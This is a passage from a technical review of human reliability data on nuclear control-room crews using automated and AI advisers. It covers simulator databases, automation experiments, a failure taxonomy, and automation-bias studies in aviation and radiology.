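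where Ta is the time available, Tr the time required and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The median diagnosis time in the 2021 data is 7.7 minutes, so a crew with 15 minutes would run out of time in about 2.5% of cases. If the crew first lost three minutes seeing through a wrong recommendation, the figure would be about 10%. The three minutes are a guess, but the rest of the calculation uses measured times.

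The NRC collects data on licensed crews through SACADA, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application. It covers simulator training, examinations and experiments, according to *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione). Plant training departments use the software in their routine work, which *SACADA for HRA* (Chang, 2018) presents as a benefit to both sides. Each data point is one crew's performance of a training objective element, an action that the scenario requires. The closest equivalent to an error is a rating of "unsatisfactory".

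A SACADA extract from 2018 or earlier held 26,153 crew performances of 2,155 elements in 86 scenarios. Of these performances, 209 (0.8%) were rated unsatisfactory and another 261 satisfactory with a shortcoming. On average, only about 12 crews had performed each element, so an analyst has to pool similar elements to get a usable human error probability (HEP). *A Method to use SACADA Data for Estimating Human Error Probabilities* (Fitch, Nelson and Grantom, 2018) notes that the data came from a single pilot plant. KAERI and NRC researchers have since jointly examined the use of both databases to estimate HEPs (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021). The databases' raw rates are not comparable, because one counts unsatisfactory ratings and the other counts unsafe acts, which are different judgements about different units of work.

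### The runs without computerised procedures

In 11 of the HuREX tube rupture runs, the computerised procedure system failed, so the crews lost an aid they normally use for every step. These runs bear on what happens when an AI adviser goes out of service. In another 11 runs, the secondary radiation detectors failed, as in the earlier example of an adviser misled by missing evidence. These bear on the unaided HEP in a case where an AI adviser might be wrong.

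Park and colleagues list these runs, but neither they nor Kim and colleagues report separate error rates for them. Kim and colleagues observe only that crews with computerised procedures tended to rely more on the exact wording of the instructions, which made clear wording more important. EMBRACE has a factor for the support function of the computer-based procedure, with a weight of 2 when the crew is moving between procedures or steps and 3 when it is operating equipment. Its table of weights does not show where either number comes from, so neither should be treated as a result of the 11 runs.

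Park and colleagues take the list of runs from a 2021 report on the Korean simulator data by the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body. The data for the missing comparison may be in that report or in KAERI's own recordings, with the seven ordinary tube rupture runs as a baseline. The comparison would be rough, because even if all 11 crews had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be above 20%. A crew also presumably notices when its procedure system stops working, but it may get no warning that a recommendation is wrong.

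### From full-scope to simplified simulators

Idaho National Laboratory set up the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) to use simplified simulators to collect human error data, mostly from students. But its database includes data from 36 licensed operators from Korean plants as well as 36 nuclear engineering students. Each participant ran the simulated plant alone with paper procedures.

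SHEEP uses two simulators. Rancor, from Idaho, is a microworld with a much reduced plant model. The Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), from KAERI, represents a 900-megawatt Westinghouse reactor and has more complicated systems and procedures. SHEEP defines errors and opportunities the same way as HuREX, but Rancor can provide data on only 12 of the 22 task types and CNS on 16. Rancor cannot provide data on diagnosis or on identifying the plant's overall state, the tasks an adviser would most directly affect.

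Park and colleagues compare the results with those from HuREX. The table below shows the number of errors over the number of opportunities for some of the tasks, with omissions and wrong actions combined and the resulting HEP in brackets.

| Task | Rancor, students | Rancor, operators | CNS, students | CNS, operators | HuREX, crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an indicator | 6/1,370 (0.0044) | 0/1,417 | 22/1,754 (0.013) | 10/1,786 (0.0056) | 19/9,572 (0.0020) |
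| Moving to another procedure step | 9/993 (0.0091) | 15/982 (0.015) | 28/2,958 (0.0095) | 6/3,038 (0.0020) | 4/71 (0.056) |
| Diagnosing | Not collectible | Not collectible | 1/20 (0.050) | 0/17 | 0/12 |
| Identifying the overall state | Not collectible | Not collectible | 9/30 (0.30) | 0/30 | 1/197 (0.0051) |
| Simple on-off control | 2/1,342 (0.0015) | 2/1,323 (0.0015) | 9/963 (0.0093) | 8/1,041 (0.0077) | 37/2,762 (0.013) |
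| Dynamic control | 22/44 (0.50) | 15/43 (0.35) | 5/118 (0.042) | 1/128 (0.0078) | 29/556 (0.052) |
| All task types | 78/8,307 (0.0094) | 54/8,368 (0.0065) | 86/9,048 (0.0095) | 28/9,360 (0.0030) | 189/31,962 (0.0059) |

Students made about 1.4 times as many errors per task as operators on Rancor, but more than three times as many on CNS. The difference was largest in identifying the plant's overall state, where students failed nine times in 30 and operators never did. Even if students read gauges almost as well as operators, they are therefore a poor substitute for them in the kind of judgement that AI advice is meant to support.

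To infer full-scope HEPs from simplified simulators, as Park and colleagues hope to do, would require a separate conversion factor for each task type. For operators on Rancor, the HEP for dynamic control was about seven times the HuREX value, and the HEP for simple on-off control was about a ninth of it. For diagnosis, there is too little data from either kind of simulator to calculate a factor. The comparison in the bottom row is also inexact. The HuREX figures for planning and instruction come from analogue control rooms, because SHEEP used paper procedures, and six of the HuREX task types have no equivalent on either simplified simulator.

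### How often operators catch their own and each other's errors

The worked example assumed that a colleague might catch half of the mistakes an operator makes by following wrong advice. HuREX records how often crews recovered from errors of any kind, but it combines recoveries by self-checking and peer-checking. In digital control rooms, crews failed to recover from 12 of 27 errors in gathering information (44%), 106 of 146 in planning and instruction (73%), 67 of 77 in execution (87%) and the single error in interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that these figures understate recovery because most recordings lasted between 3 and 40 minutes. A real crew might recover later, after a shift change or during a second pass through the procedure once the plant is stable.

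In SHEEP, participants worked alone, so every recovery was their own. Excluding unguided manipulations, operators recovered from 12 of 52 errors on Rancor and 3 of 27 on CNS. Students recovered from 6 of 68 on Rancor and none of 82 on CNS. When participants noticed a mistake at once, they began correcting it within seconds. Otherwise, they noticed only when the procedure or an indication brought them back to the same equipment. Three operators who forgot to start the feedwater pumps took 37, 206 and 300 seconds to notice. These are some of the few measured detection times for operators' own errors, and they suggest that detection times for wrong advice could also have a long tail.

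Park and colleagues use the two data sets to estimate the effect of peer-checking. They argue that the probabilities of failing to recover an error by self-checking and by peer-checking should be multiplied. Dividing the HuREX figures by those of operators alone on CNS then gives the share of errors left after self-checking that colleagues also missed, which is 48% for information, 87% for planning and 98% for execution. The assumption that colleagues catch half would then hold for information errors but greatly overstate how many execution errors they catch. However, the CNS figures are based on 12, 6 and 9 errors, and the method compares one person on a simplified simulator with a full crew in a real control room layout.

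The Cause-Based Decision Tree, an older human reliability analysis method, multiplies a human error probability by 0.1 for self-review and by 0.5 for an extra crew member. The first multiplier implies that operators catch nine in ten of their own errors. In the SHEEP data, they caught between one in ten and one in four, and Park and colleagues suggest that the multipliers may need adjusting. None of these errors began with a recommendation that the whole crew had read, so applying the peer-checking figures to AI advice would probably overstate the protection.

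### Errors under automatic control

RIL 2024-05, the NRC report by Park and colleagues, also contains the only analysis in these databases of how automation affects error. It uses three start-up scenarios on Rancor, one fully automatic, one with manual control of the rods that regulate the reactor, and one with manual control of feedwater. Twenty operators and 20 students took part, and 15 operators and 15 students ran each scenario, for 90 runs in total. The researchers coded each task as automated or manual and each result as error or no error, then tested whether the two were associated.

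| Group | Spearman correlation | Logistic regression result | Significant at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.094 | 4.119 | Yes |
| Operators | 0.035 | 1.683 | No |
| Both | 0.066 | 2.651 | Yes |

Park and colleagues interpret the regression results as multipliers on the human error probability (HEP), which would make students about four times as likely to err on automated tasks. They attribute this to divided attention. While the automatic rod control raised the reactor's power, participants had to use bypass valves to keep the core below 399°C and prevent a reactor trip. Many students started the automation and then stopped watching the temperature.

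The evidence is weaker than the fourfold figure suggests. The correlations are close to zero, the significance threshold is lenient, and the report gives no confidence intervals. Each person contributed many tasks, but the report describes no adjustment for that. The figures appear to be odds ratios, which exaggerate the ratio of probabilities when errors are common, and errors in dynamic control on Rancor were very common. Manual rod control also generally took more steps, so the automated and manual tasks differed in more than automation.

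The result for operators was not significant, and Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may cancel the effect. Their list of errors gives some reason to doubt this. In the fully automatic start-up, six of the 15 licensed operators tripped the reactor, three of them after noticing the rising temperature late. Among the 15 students, the list records three who tripped the reactor and two more who never checked the temperature. The operators may have done badly because Rancor behaves differently from their own plant, but a result of 1.683 from so few people fits a real effect as well as it fits no effect.

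The rod control in these runs carried out the participants' commands. It made no recommendations and was never wrong, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often people follow wrong advice. They do show that people can stop monitoring something while automation handles a related task, which is relevant to an adviser that fails to give advice when it should.

### Compilations and a controlled baseline

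The NRC has also gathered error data from published work in nuclear and other fields. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra) sorts these data into 27 tables, which provide much of the basis for IDHEAS-ECA. Twenty tables cover the performance influencing factors. The others cover the lowest human error probabilities observed, combinations of factors, time needed, dependence, recovery and the main causes of failure. The quality of each entry depends on its source, and the sources range from plant operation and simulators to laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

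Some entries are directly relevant to the worked example, including one that compares how long crews took to isolate a ruptured steam generator in real and simulated events. No table is specifically about AI advice or reliance on automation. Studies of automation might appear under factors such as information reliability or how clearly a system shows its behaviour, but an analyst would have to check whether each study counted responses to wrong output separately.

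*The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020) is a review of error data for computer interfaces that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned from the consultancy Frazer-Nash. It describes an earlier British assessment in which THERP, SPAR-H and a related method gave human error probabilities (HEPs) about ten times lower than published data on computer interfaces suggested. The same assessment found, paradoxically, that whole tasks, such as restarting a reactor, came out ten times more reliable than single clicks on icons and buttons, though the data were sparse. One explanation could be that people correct most wrong clicks before they matter, so the result depends heavily on whether a corrected click counts as an error.

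The reviewers noted that HuREX did not appear to include errors in navigating between screens. A year later, Kim and colleagues reported no execution errors caused by navigation in the APR-1400 data and gave three reasons: HuREX does not count a wrong screen that the operator soon leaves, trained operators know the displays well, and any screen is one or two steps from the main one. Quickly corrected errors will also be a problem for data on AI advice, since operators may accept a wrong recommendation and drop it 30 seconds later. Experimenters should record such reversals even if they do not count them as errors.

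The review also describes an experiment in which 60 engineering students followed computerised emergency procedures under five time limits, from 0.8 to 1.6 times a standard operating time. Average error rates fell from 0.6 to 0.1 as the limits got longer. The rates are too high to apply to licensed crews, but a study of AI advice should set its time limits deliberately because they can greatly affect how often people make errors.

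The NRC uses its Human Performance Test Facility for controlled comparisons. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) explains that experiments with real crews are hard to control because a crew can take many paths to a good outcome. In the facility's baseline method, a formerly licensed operator on the research team plays the senior reactor operator and keeps every session on the same path. Participants act as reactor operators while researchers measure their accuracy and reaction time, and assess their workload with questionnaires and physiological sensors such as electroencephalography. The team developed the method in three experiments with novices, then tested it with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator.

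This method would show every participant the same wrong recommendation at the same moment. However, a scripted supervisor cannot catch the participant's mistakes as a real one might, so the method is better suited to measuring how often single operators follow wrong recommendations than how often crews do. The facility has since run two experiments on levels of automation that measured trust in the automation and dependence on it.

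### Coverage of the parameters

Researchers have continued to collect human reliability data, but not with AI advice as the announced subject. IAPSAM's *Human Reliability Analysis Data Workshop Agenda* (2024) lists planned presentations by researchers from South Korea, Norway, Japan and the United States on their programmes, and no title mentions AI. Everything in these databases is consistent with Nuclear AI Wiki's narrower claim that data are missing on human error rates with LLM advisers in nuclear settings. Whether its broader claim about all human-AI interaction holds depends on experiments outside the databases.

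In the table below, "direct" means that a database counts both licensed operators' errors and their opportunities for error, for the quantity itself. "Partial" means that it has measurements of something close enough to serve as a baseline or rough bound.

| Quantity | Coverage | Nearest data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (a) | None | None | Any record of an adviser's recommendations |
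| Wrong-follow rate (f) | None | Errors under automatic rod control in SHEEP | Wrong recommendations and the responses to them |
| Correct-override rate (o) | None | None | Right recommendations and the responses to them |
| Unaided HEP (h), procedural tasks | Direct | HuREX, with SHEEP and SACADA in support | Breakdown by scenario, including the runs with failed aids or detectors |
| Unaided HEP (h), diagnosis | Partial | 12 opportunities in HuREX and 17 for operators in SHEEP | Enough diagnoses to narrow the interval |
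| Error rate after rejection | None | None | Crews that have just rejected advice |
| Silent failure to advise | None | Late temperature checks in SHEEP | Events in which an adviser should have spoken and did not |
| Time to detect a wrong recommendation | Partial | Diagnosis times in HuREX and self-recovery times in SHEEP | Times from a wrong recommendation to its rejection |
| Recovery by a second crew member | Partial | Combined self-checking and peer-checking in HuREX | Recovery when the whole crew has read the same advice |
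| Loss of unaided skill | None | Training records in SACADA, as a possible baseline | The same crews before and after months with an adviser |

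## Simulator experiments on automation and operator aids

The databases contain no cases in which operators received a recommendation they could follow or reject, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments that gave operators some form of automation or decision aid. Most of these experiments measured trust, workload or speed. None of the ones described below report how often operators acted on a wrong recommendation, but several suggest when operators are likely to do so and how an experimenter should make a decision aid fail.

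Much of the work comes from IFE's laboratory in Halden. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) dates the laboratory's full-scope experiments on automation to between 1997 and 2010. These experiments focused on levels of automation and how much operators could see of what the automation was doing.

### Trust and self-assessment

In *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, Halden researchers used simulator data to find out whether trust in automation is linked to how well operators judge their own work. They compared rule-based scenarios, where operators can match the situation to a rule they already have, such as a procedure, with knowledge-based scenarios, where operators have to reason from their understanding of the plant.

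Trust and the accuracy of self-assessment were unrelated in the rule-based scenarios but highly correlated in the knowledge-based ones. In the knowledge-based scenarios, operators with high trust overestimated their performance, those with low trust underestimated it, and those with intermediate trust judged it realistically.

A crew that overestimates its performance has less reason to look for a mistake, so high trust could make a crew slower to notice that it has isolated the wrong steam generator. The correlation does not prove this, because crews that believe they are doing well may report more trust in the automation as a result. It also does not show that intermediate trust is the right target for every system. High trust would be well calibrated for an adviser that was wrong only once in a thousand times.

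A study of AI advice that used only accidents with a clear procedure might miss these effects, but there is little data on licensed crews in other situations. Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, reanalysed a simulator study of five licensed crews whose procedures were insufficient, to examine whether procedures bias decisions. This is a rough precedent for AI advice, since a procedure is also an authoritative instruction that sometimes does not fit the case. However, five crews are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if none made a particular error, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

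### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The lumberjack model, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, predicts that as automation takes over more of a task, people perform better and have less to do, but lose track of the situation and perform worse when the automation fails. Applied to an AI adviser, the model implies that crews would check a better adviser less. In the worked example, cutting the adviser's error rate from 5% to 1% lowers the HEP from 0.0163 to 0.0041 if the wrong-follow rate stays at 0.3. If that rate rose to 0.8 as crews came to rely on the adviser, the HEP would fall only to 0.0090, slightly below the 0.01 for a crew working alone.

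Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures on a full-scope nuclear simulator. Situation awareness, a crew's understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next, rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the model's prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advise practitioners to be cautious about extending the model's predictions from simple to complex work, and urge researchers to put more resources into testing it in complex settings.

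Other researchers dispute the result and have criticised the experiment's methods. Failing to find an effect is also weak evidence of no effect, particularly when full-scope experiments can seldom recruit many crews. The crews were following procedures, which is close to the rule-based work in which the Halden trust study also found no correlation. The result gives some reason to doubt that professionals stop checking good automation, but no reassurance about an adviser that diagnoses unfamiliar faults.

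Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, had novice students carry out an emergency procedure on a generic simulator at two levels of automation. Under management by consent, the automation acts when the operator directs it to. Under management by exception, it proceeds on its own unless particular circumstances arise.

More automation did not reduce the students' workload. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* reports average workload scores of 22.2 under consent and 25.4 under exception, not a significant difference. Under exception, students felt significantly more time pressure (28.1 against 19.1), perhaps because the automation set the pace. They also responded about 19% faster to a secondary task, so they may have had more attention to spare. Trust in the automation correlated at 0.37 and 0.43 with scores on a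 general trust questionnaire, which suggests that wrong-follow rates will vary between people as well as between systems. The reported results include no error rate for the procedure itself.

### How experimenters make automation fail

Whether automation makes failures worse depends partly on what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about human performance. Under the narrow definition, automation fails only when it breaks down or produces bad output. They use three aviation events to challenge this view, and Skraaning makes the same point with the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation worked as designed but received unreliable input. The definition is too broad if it includes every bad outcome involving automation, because a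 model's success or failure in predicting one such outcome is then little evidence of how well it predicts the others.

Skraaning and Jamieson propose a taxonomy instead. Elementary failures occur in the automation itself, such as a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power. Systemic failures arise from how the automation fits into the plant, even if every part of the automation works as designed. The taxonomy also covers problems in how people and automation interact, including misleading support to operators. The table below illustrates some of its entries with invented examples of an adviser failing during a tube rupture.

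| Failure in the taxonomy | Example with an AI adviser | What the crew could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The automation's output is missing | The adviser gives no diagnosis | Obvious if the screen goes blank, but easy to miss if silence normally means that nothing is wrong |
| A sensor that feeds the automation is faulty or unavailable | The radiation monitor on the ruptured generator is out of service, and the adviser names the other generator | The monitor's status, if anyone checks it |
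| The automation works as intended but outside its design basis | Tubes rupture in two generators, and an adviser designed for single ruptures names one | Little at first, because the recommendation is partly right |
| Active automatic systems hide a failed component | Automatic level control masks the leak, and the adviser reports a minor disturbance | Small or late changes in the readings |
| The way the plant presents the automation invites misuse | Training describes the adviser as reliable for every kind of rupture | Nothing on the screen |

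Experimenters can easily make an adviser fail by having it name the wrong generator while every instrument reads correctly. This tests only errors that the crew can catch by checking the instruments. It leaves out cases like the earlier ATHEANA example, in which the same fault misleads both the adviser and the crew.

Such a shared fault also invalidates an assumption in the worked example, which gave a crew that rejected wrong advice the same HEP as a crew with no adviser on an average task. If the fault also deprives the crew of its best evidence, the crew may fail far more often. If its error rate after rejecting wrong advice were 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the adviser were wrong 5% of the time, the overall HEP would rise from 0.0163 to about 0.023, even if the wrong-follow rate stayed at 0.3. An experimenter therefore has to simulate the cause of the wrong advice, including its effect on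 the instruments.

The taxonomy's categories overlap. A failed sensor can cause misleading support, so a single event can belong under both. Researchers who want to pool results from different experiments should record the cause of each failure separately from the advice the operator saw.

Halden has begun to test systemic failures directly. Skraaning describes small experiments in which operators work alone on a simulator of a single small modular reactor. In his example, the automation continues to run toward its programmed goals without detecting that equipment has failed. This masks the failure from the operator, and automatic systems counteract one another. The programme in IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2023* (2023) lists a talk by Skraaning, Odéen and Jamieson on operators' responses to such failures, based on Halden report HTOR-052. That report is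 a good place to look for data on operators misled by automation, although experiments with lone operators cannot show how a crew would recover.

In a pilot experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, licensed operators used a generic pressurised water reactor simulator in which some indicators showed false values to imitate a cyberattack. The same technique could recreate the loss of evidence behind a wrong recommendation.

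### Showing operators how the automation works

Designers often hope that operators will catch more errors if they can see how a system reached its output. This is usually called transparency, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that the word has two opposite meanings. In human factors research, it means that operators can see into the automation, including its goals, activities and limits, whereas in fields such as teleoperation it means that the technology is so unobtrusive that users seem to work directly on the task. A designer asked for a "transparent" adviser could therefore put either more or less information on the screen.

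The evidence that more transparency helps operators is mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on the leading design model, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, which came from US military research. More transparency sometimes improved performance, but not consistently from one level of the model to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to parts of the measure, and one experiment found no effect on situation awareness. Trust rose convincingly in some experiments, but only in particular blocks of data in others. Designs at the same nominal level also displayed different information.

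"With explanation" and "without explanation" are poor descriptions of experimental conditions, because a tube rupture adviser could show its confidence, the readings it used or a paragraph of reasoning, and each might have a different effect on how often operators follow wrong advice. The issue already applies to the computerised operator support systems that Idaho National Laboratory has been developing, which assess faults and recommend actions but do not carry them out. Skraaning and colleagues say a key question before plants adopt such a system is how much of its logic operators need to understand.

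### An AI aid in a simulated chemical plant

A more direct comparison comes from outside nuclear power. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025) recruited 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided the participants into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87.

The first group had paper procedures and an unfiltered alarm system. The second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI decision support system. The AI system detected the fault early, described the likely consequences and gave recovery steps that resembled the normal procedure but were much shorter and fitted to the situation.

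Participants faced three scenarios. In the easy one, automatic pressure control failed in the methanol tank and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the medium one, the main nitrogen supply failed and they had to manage a backup that started slowly. In the hard one, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. They had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator could be expected to have repaired the fault.

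The AI group reacted and recovered faster than the third group in the easy and medium scenarios. Its overall performance was also significantly better, but Amazu and colleagues defined overall performance in those scenarios by recovery time, so this is not a separate finding. The error rate did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario. In human reliability terms, the aid reduced the chance of running out of time, but its effect on mistakes is unknown.

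Amazu and colleagues then estimated the probability of success using a logistic regression and a Bayesian network, which represents how the measured variables depend on one another.

| Scenario | Model | Basic support | Filtered alarms | Filtered alarms and on-screen procedures | Both, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Bayesian network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Easy | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
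| Medium | Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Medium | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Hard | Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Hard | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The two models give different results for the hard scenario. In the logistic regression, the AI group does best, while in the Bayesian network it does worse than the two groups with filtered alarms and no AI. The logistic regression uses one coefficient for the group number, from 1 to 4, which assumes that each added form of support changes the odds of success by the same factor. The steady rise across the groups is partly a result of that assumption and should not count as evidence that the AI helped. The Bayesian network doesn't prove that the AI did harm either, because with 21 people in each of the last two groups, even a true difference of 25 percentage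 points would have less than an even chance of reaching statistical significance.

The hard scenario still gives reason for caution about the worked example, in which an adviser helps most with decisions that crews find hard because following right advice leads to success. Participants in the hard scenario failed more than half the time, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the AI produced no detectable gain. They may have had no time to read the advice during the alarm flood, or they may have followed it and still lost control of the temperature. The published comparisons do not report whether participants followed each recommendation, so they cannot be used to distinguish these explanations. Experiments on nuclear advice need to record this even when the advice is right.

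Amazu and colleagues describe no condition in which the AI gave wrong advice, but one result suggests what might happen. In the easy scenario, the AI group opened significantly fewer procedures than the group with on-screen procedures alone. This saves time when the advice is right, but if it had been wrong, those participants would have skipped a document that might have contradicted it.

The experiment also tested whether ordinary control system logs could predict failure. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of outcomes correctly and identified 78% of the failures. For comparison, a rule that always predicted success would have been right in about 72% of the test cases. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but it partly overlaps with the outcome, because a run in the hard scenario counted as an error if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm.

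Of the participants' own actions, the number of alarms they acknowledged and the number of displays they opened helped somewhat to predict failure, but how fast they first reacted did not. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaires to the logistic regression, self-rated situation awareness and workload predicted failure, but training and familiarity did not. Logs of such actions are easy to collect and could show whether an operator opened the display that contradicted a recommendation. Researchers would still need to count how often operators followed wrong recommendations, because a run can fail for many other reasons.

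### AI aids for nuclear tasks

At least one experiment has tested a decision aid on a nuclear diagnosis task. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators completed training, passed qualification tests, and then used a system that helped them identify which abnormal operating procedure applied. The experimenters recommended the system as a training tool that improved performance and reduced mental burden. The task is close to the diagnosis step in a tube rupture, but better average performance does not show how the students responded when the system was wrong.

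For language models, the most relevant work is at Idaho. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 human factors papers, of which 21 dealt with trustworthiness and only six with perceived risk. They concluded that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation relate to trust in LLMs. In June 2025 they were running experiments on whether colour-coding an LLM's confidence changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, and were extending the work to compare university students with laboratory employees. These experiments could measure a wrong-follow rate if some of the outputs were wrong and the researchers counted responses to the wrong outputs separately.

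Much other recent work describes operator aids without testing them in experiments with operators. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a display that lists possible diagnoses with confidence levels, reasons and the time left before a reactor trip. Their paper covers only design and implementation. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) proposes a language model that receives live data from a test facility and answers operators' questions, such as whether it is safe to increase reactor power. An experiment should include wrong answers to questions like this, because a description of the software does not show how an operator would respond to them.

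Cho and Lee's display also makes the wrong-follow rate harder to measure, because advice that lists the right diagnosis second is only partly right. Researchers could count the advice as wrong whenever the first entry is wrong, and report separately how often operators choose a lower entry. They need to choose a rule before the first trial.

Some studies evaluate interfaces without measuring users' errors. For example, a 2025 conference session of the American Nuclear Society included a heuristic evaluation of a maintenance chatbot, in which reviewers inspect the design against a list of principles. This method can find a confusing screen, but it cannot produce a human error probability (HEP). Ung's 2025 doctoral thesis from Montreal, *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, addresses the right subject and is worth checking for data on how participants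 responded when the tool's diagnosis was wrong.

New results may come from the Halden meeting that opens on 12 October 2026. The draft programme in IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2026) includes a simulator study of how operators perform after losing an overview display they rely on, which is a useful parallel to losing an AI adviser. In a talk on over-reliance on AI support, Kang and Koo of KAERI are due to present a framework based on "deliberate cognitive friction", which seems to mean making operators pause or think before they accept advice. The talk's title does not mention an experiment.

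### How far the claim of missing data holds

Empirical data on automation in general do exist. Halden alone has decades of experiments with operators, and there are also the start-up runs on Rancor and the student study by Schreck and colleagues. In many of these experiments, however, the automation acted on the plant while the operator supervised. An operator who misses a failure of the automation has failed to intervene, which is a different error from isolating the wrong generator because an adviser recommended it. These data are therefore more useful for estimating what happens when an adviser gives no advice than for estimating how often operators follow wrong advice.

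For machine-learning aids, the claim is too strong when applied to process control, because the formaldehyde experiment measured people using one. The claim is harder to judge for nuclear power. The experiment with 32 students tested a decision aid on a nuclear task, but that aid may not have used machine learning, and an older rule-based system would not refute a claim about AI. Both settings still lack a count of responses to wrong advice.

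The claim that there are no empirical data is strongest for language models. In mid-2025, Yamani and colleagues described the nuclear risks as unstudied, and Hildebrandt's wiki reported no data from nuclear AI evaluations as of April 2026. Results from the Idaho experiments could make this broad claim obsolete, and may already have done so. They would not necessarily fill the gap in a PSA, because measurements of trust and eye movements in students and laboratory staff do not provide error rates for licensed crews. An analyst who has to justify a placeholder should therefore say that data are missing on how often licensed operators act on wrong recommendations in a defined task, rather than write "no empirical data".

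## What can be borrowed from medicine, aviation and other fields

Researchers in medicine and aviation have measured how often people act on wrong automated advice, which the nuclear experiments did not. Their rates run from about 15% to nearly 100%. An analyst cannot copy any of these rates into a PSA, but can use them to set a range for how often nuclear operators would follow wrong advice, as long as the range is widened for each difference between the original study and a control room.

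### Simulated cockpits

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiments in the 1990s. The first study in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, had 80 undergraduates do a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map never were.

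Across 100 events, the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%) and missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Participants without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events (3%). Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the average of 2.44 missed events implies 59%.

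Participants still made fewer errors overall with the aid, about 11 in 100 events compared with 16 without it, because students working alone often failed on ordinary events. But 6.4 of the 11 errors came from the aid's wrong directives and silences. A licensed crew that made only one error in 100 such events unaided would have done far worse with this aid, as the worked example predicts for easy tasks.

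To test whether a colleague helps, Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student also watched for events while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the single students. Neither an instruction to verify every directive nor the word "Verify" on the screen had a significant effect. Teaching participants about automation bias cut the rate of following wrong directives from 64% with ordinary training to 43%, but it did not reduce missed events. Students doing arithmetic are a weak model of a control room crew, though the result does show that adding a second person does not always reduce errors.

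Three further studies used written scenarios, one of them set in a nuclear plant. Sixty-one students read that a computer and the gauges gave conflicting readings on whether the reactor was overheating, and how reliable each source was. With both sources equally visible, the students showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flying task had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and disbelieved them. The students did prefer action, and sided with whichever source indicated a shutdown about 68% of the time. The wrong-follow rate may therefore differ between wrong advice to act and wrong advice to wait.

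Professional pilots did no better than students. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in a realistic airliner simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. The near-100% rate comes from a single event, so it may reflect how pilots respond to fire alarms as much as how they respond to automation.

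### Doctors who received wrong advice

Newer medical experiments use language models and professional participants. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the output and added none. The single diagnosis was wrong in 25% of cases, the first entry in the list in 35%, and the diagnosis with reasoning in 20%.

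When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time with the single answer, 30% with the reasoning, and 63% to 80% with the list. The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Only the group that saw the reasoning was significantly more accurate than radiologists working alone, by 12.2 percentage points.

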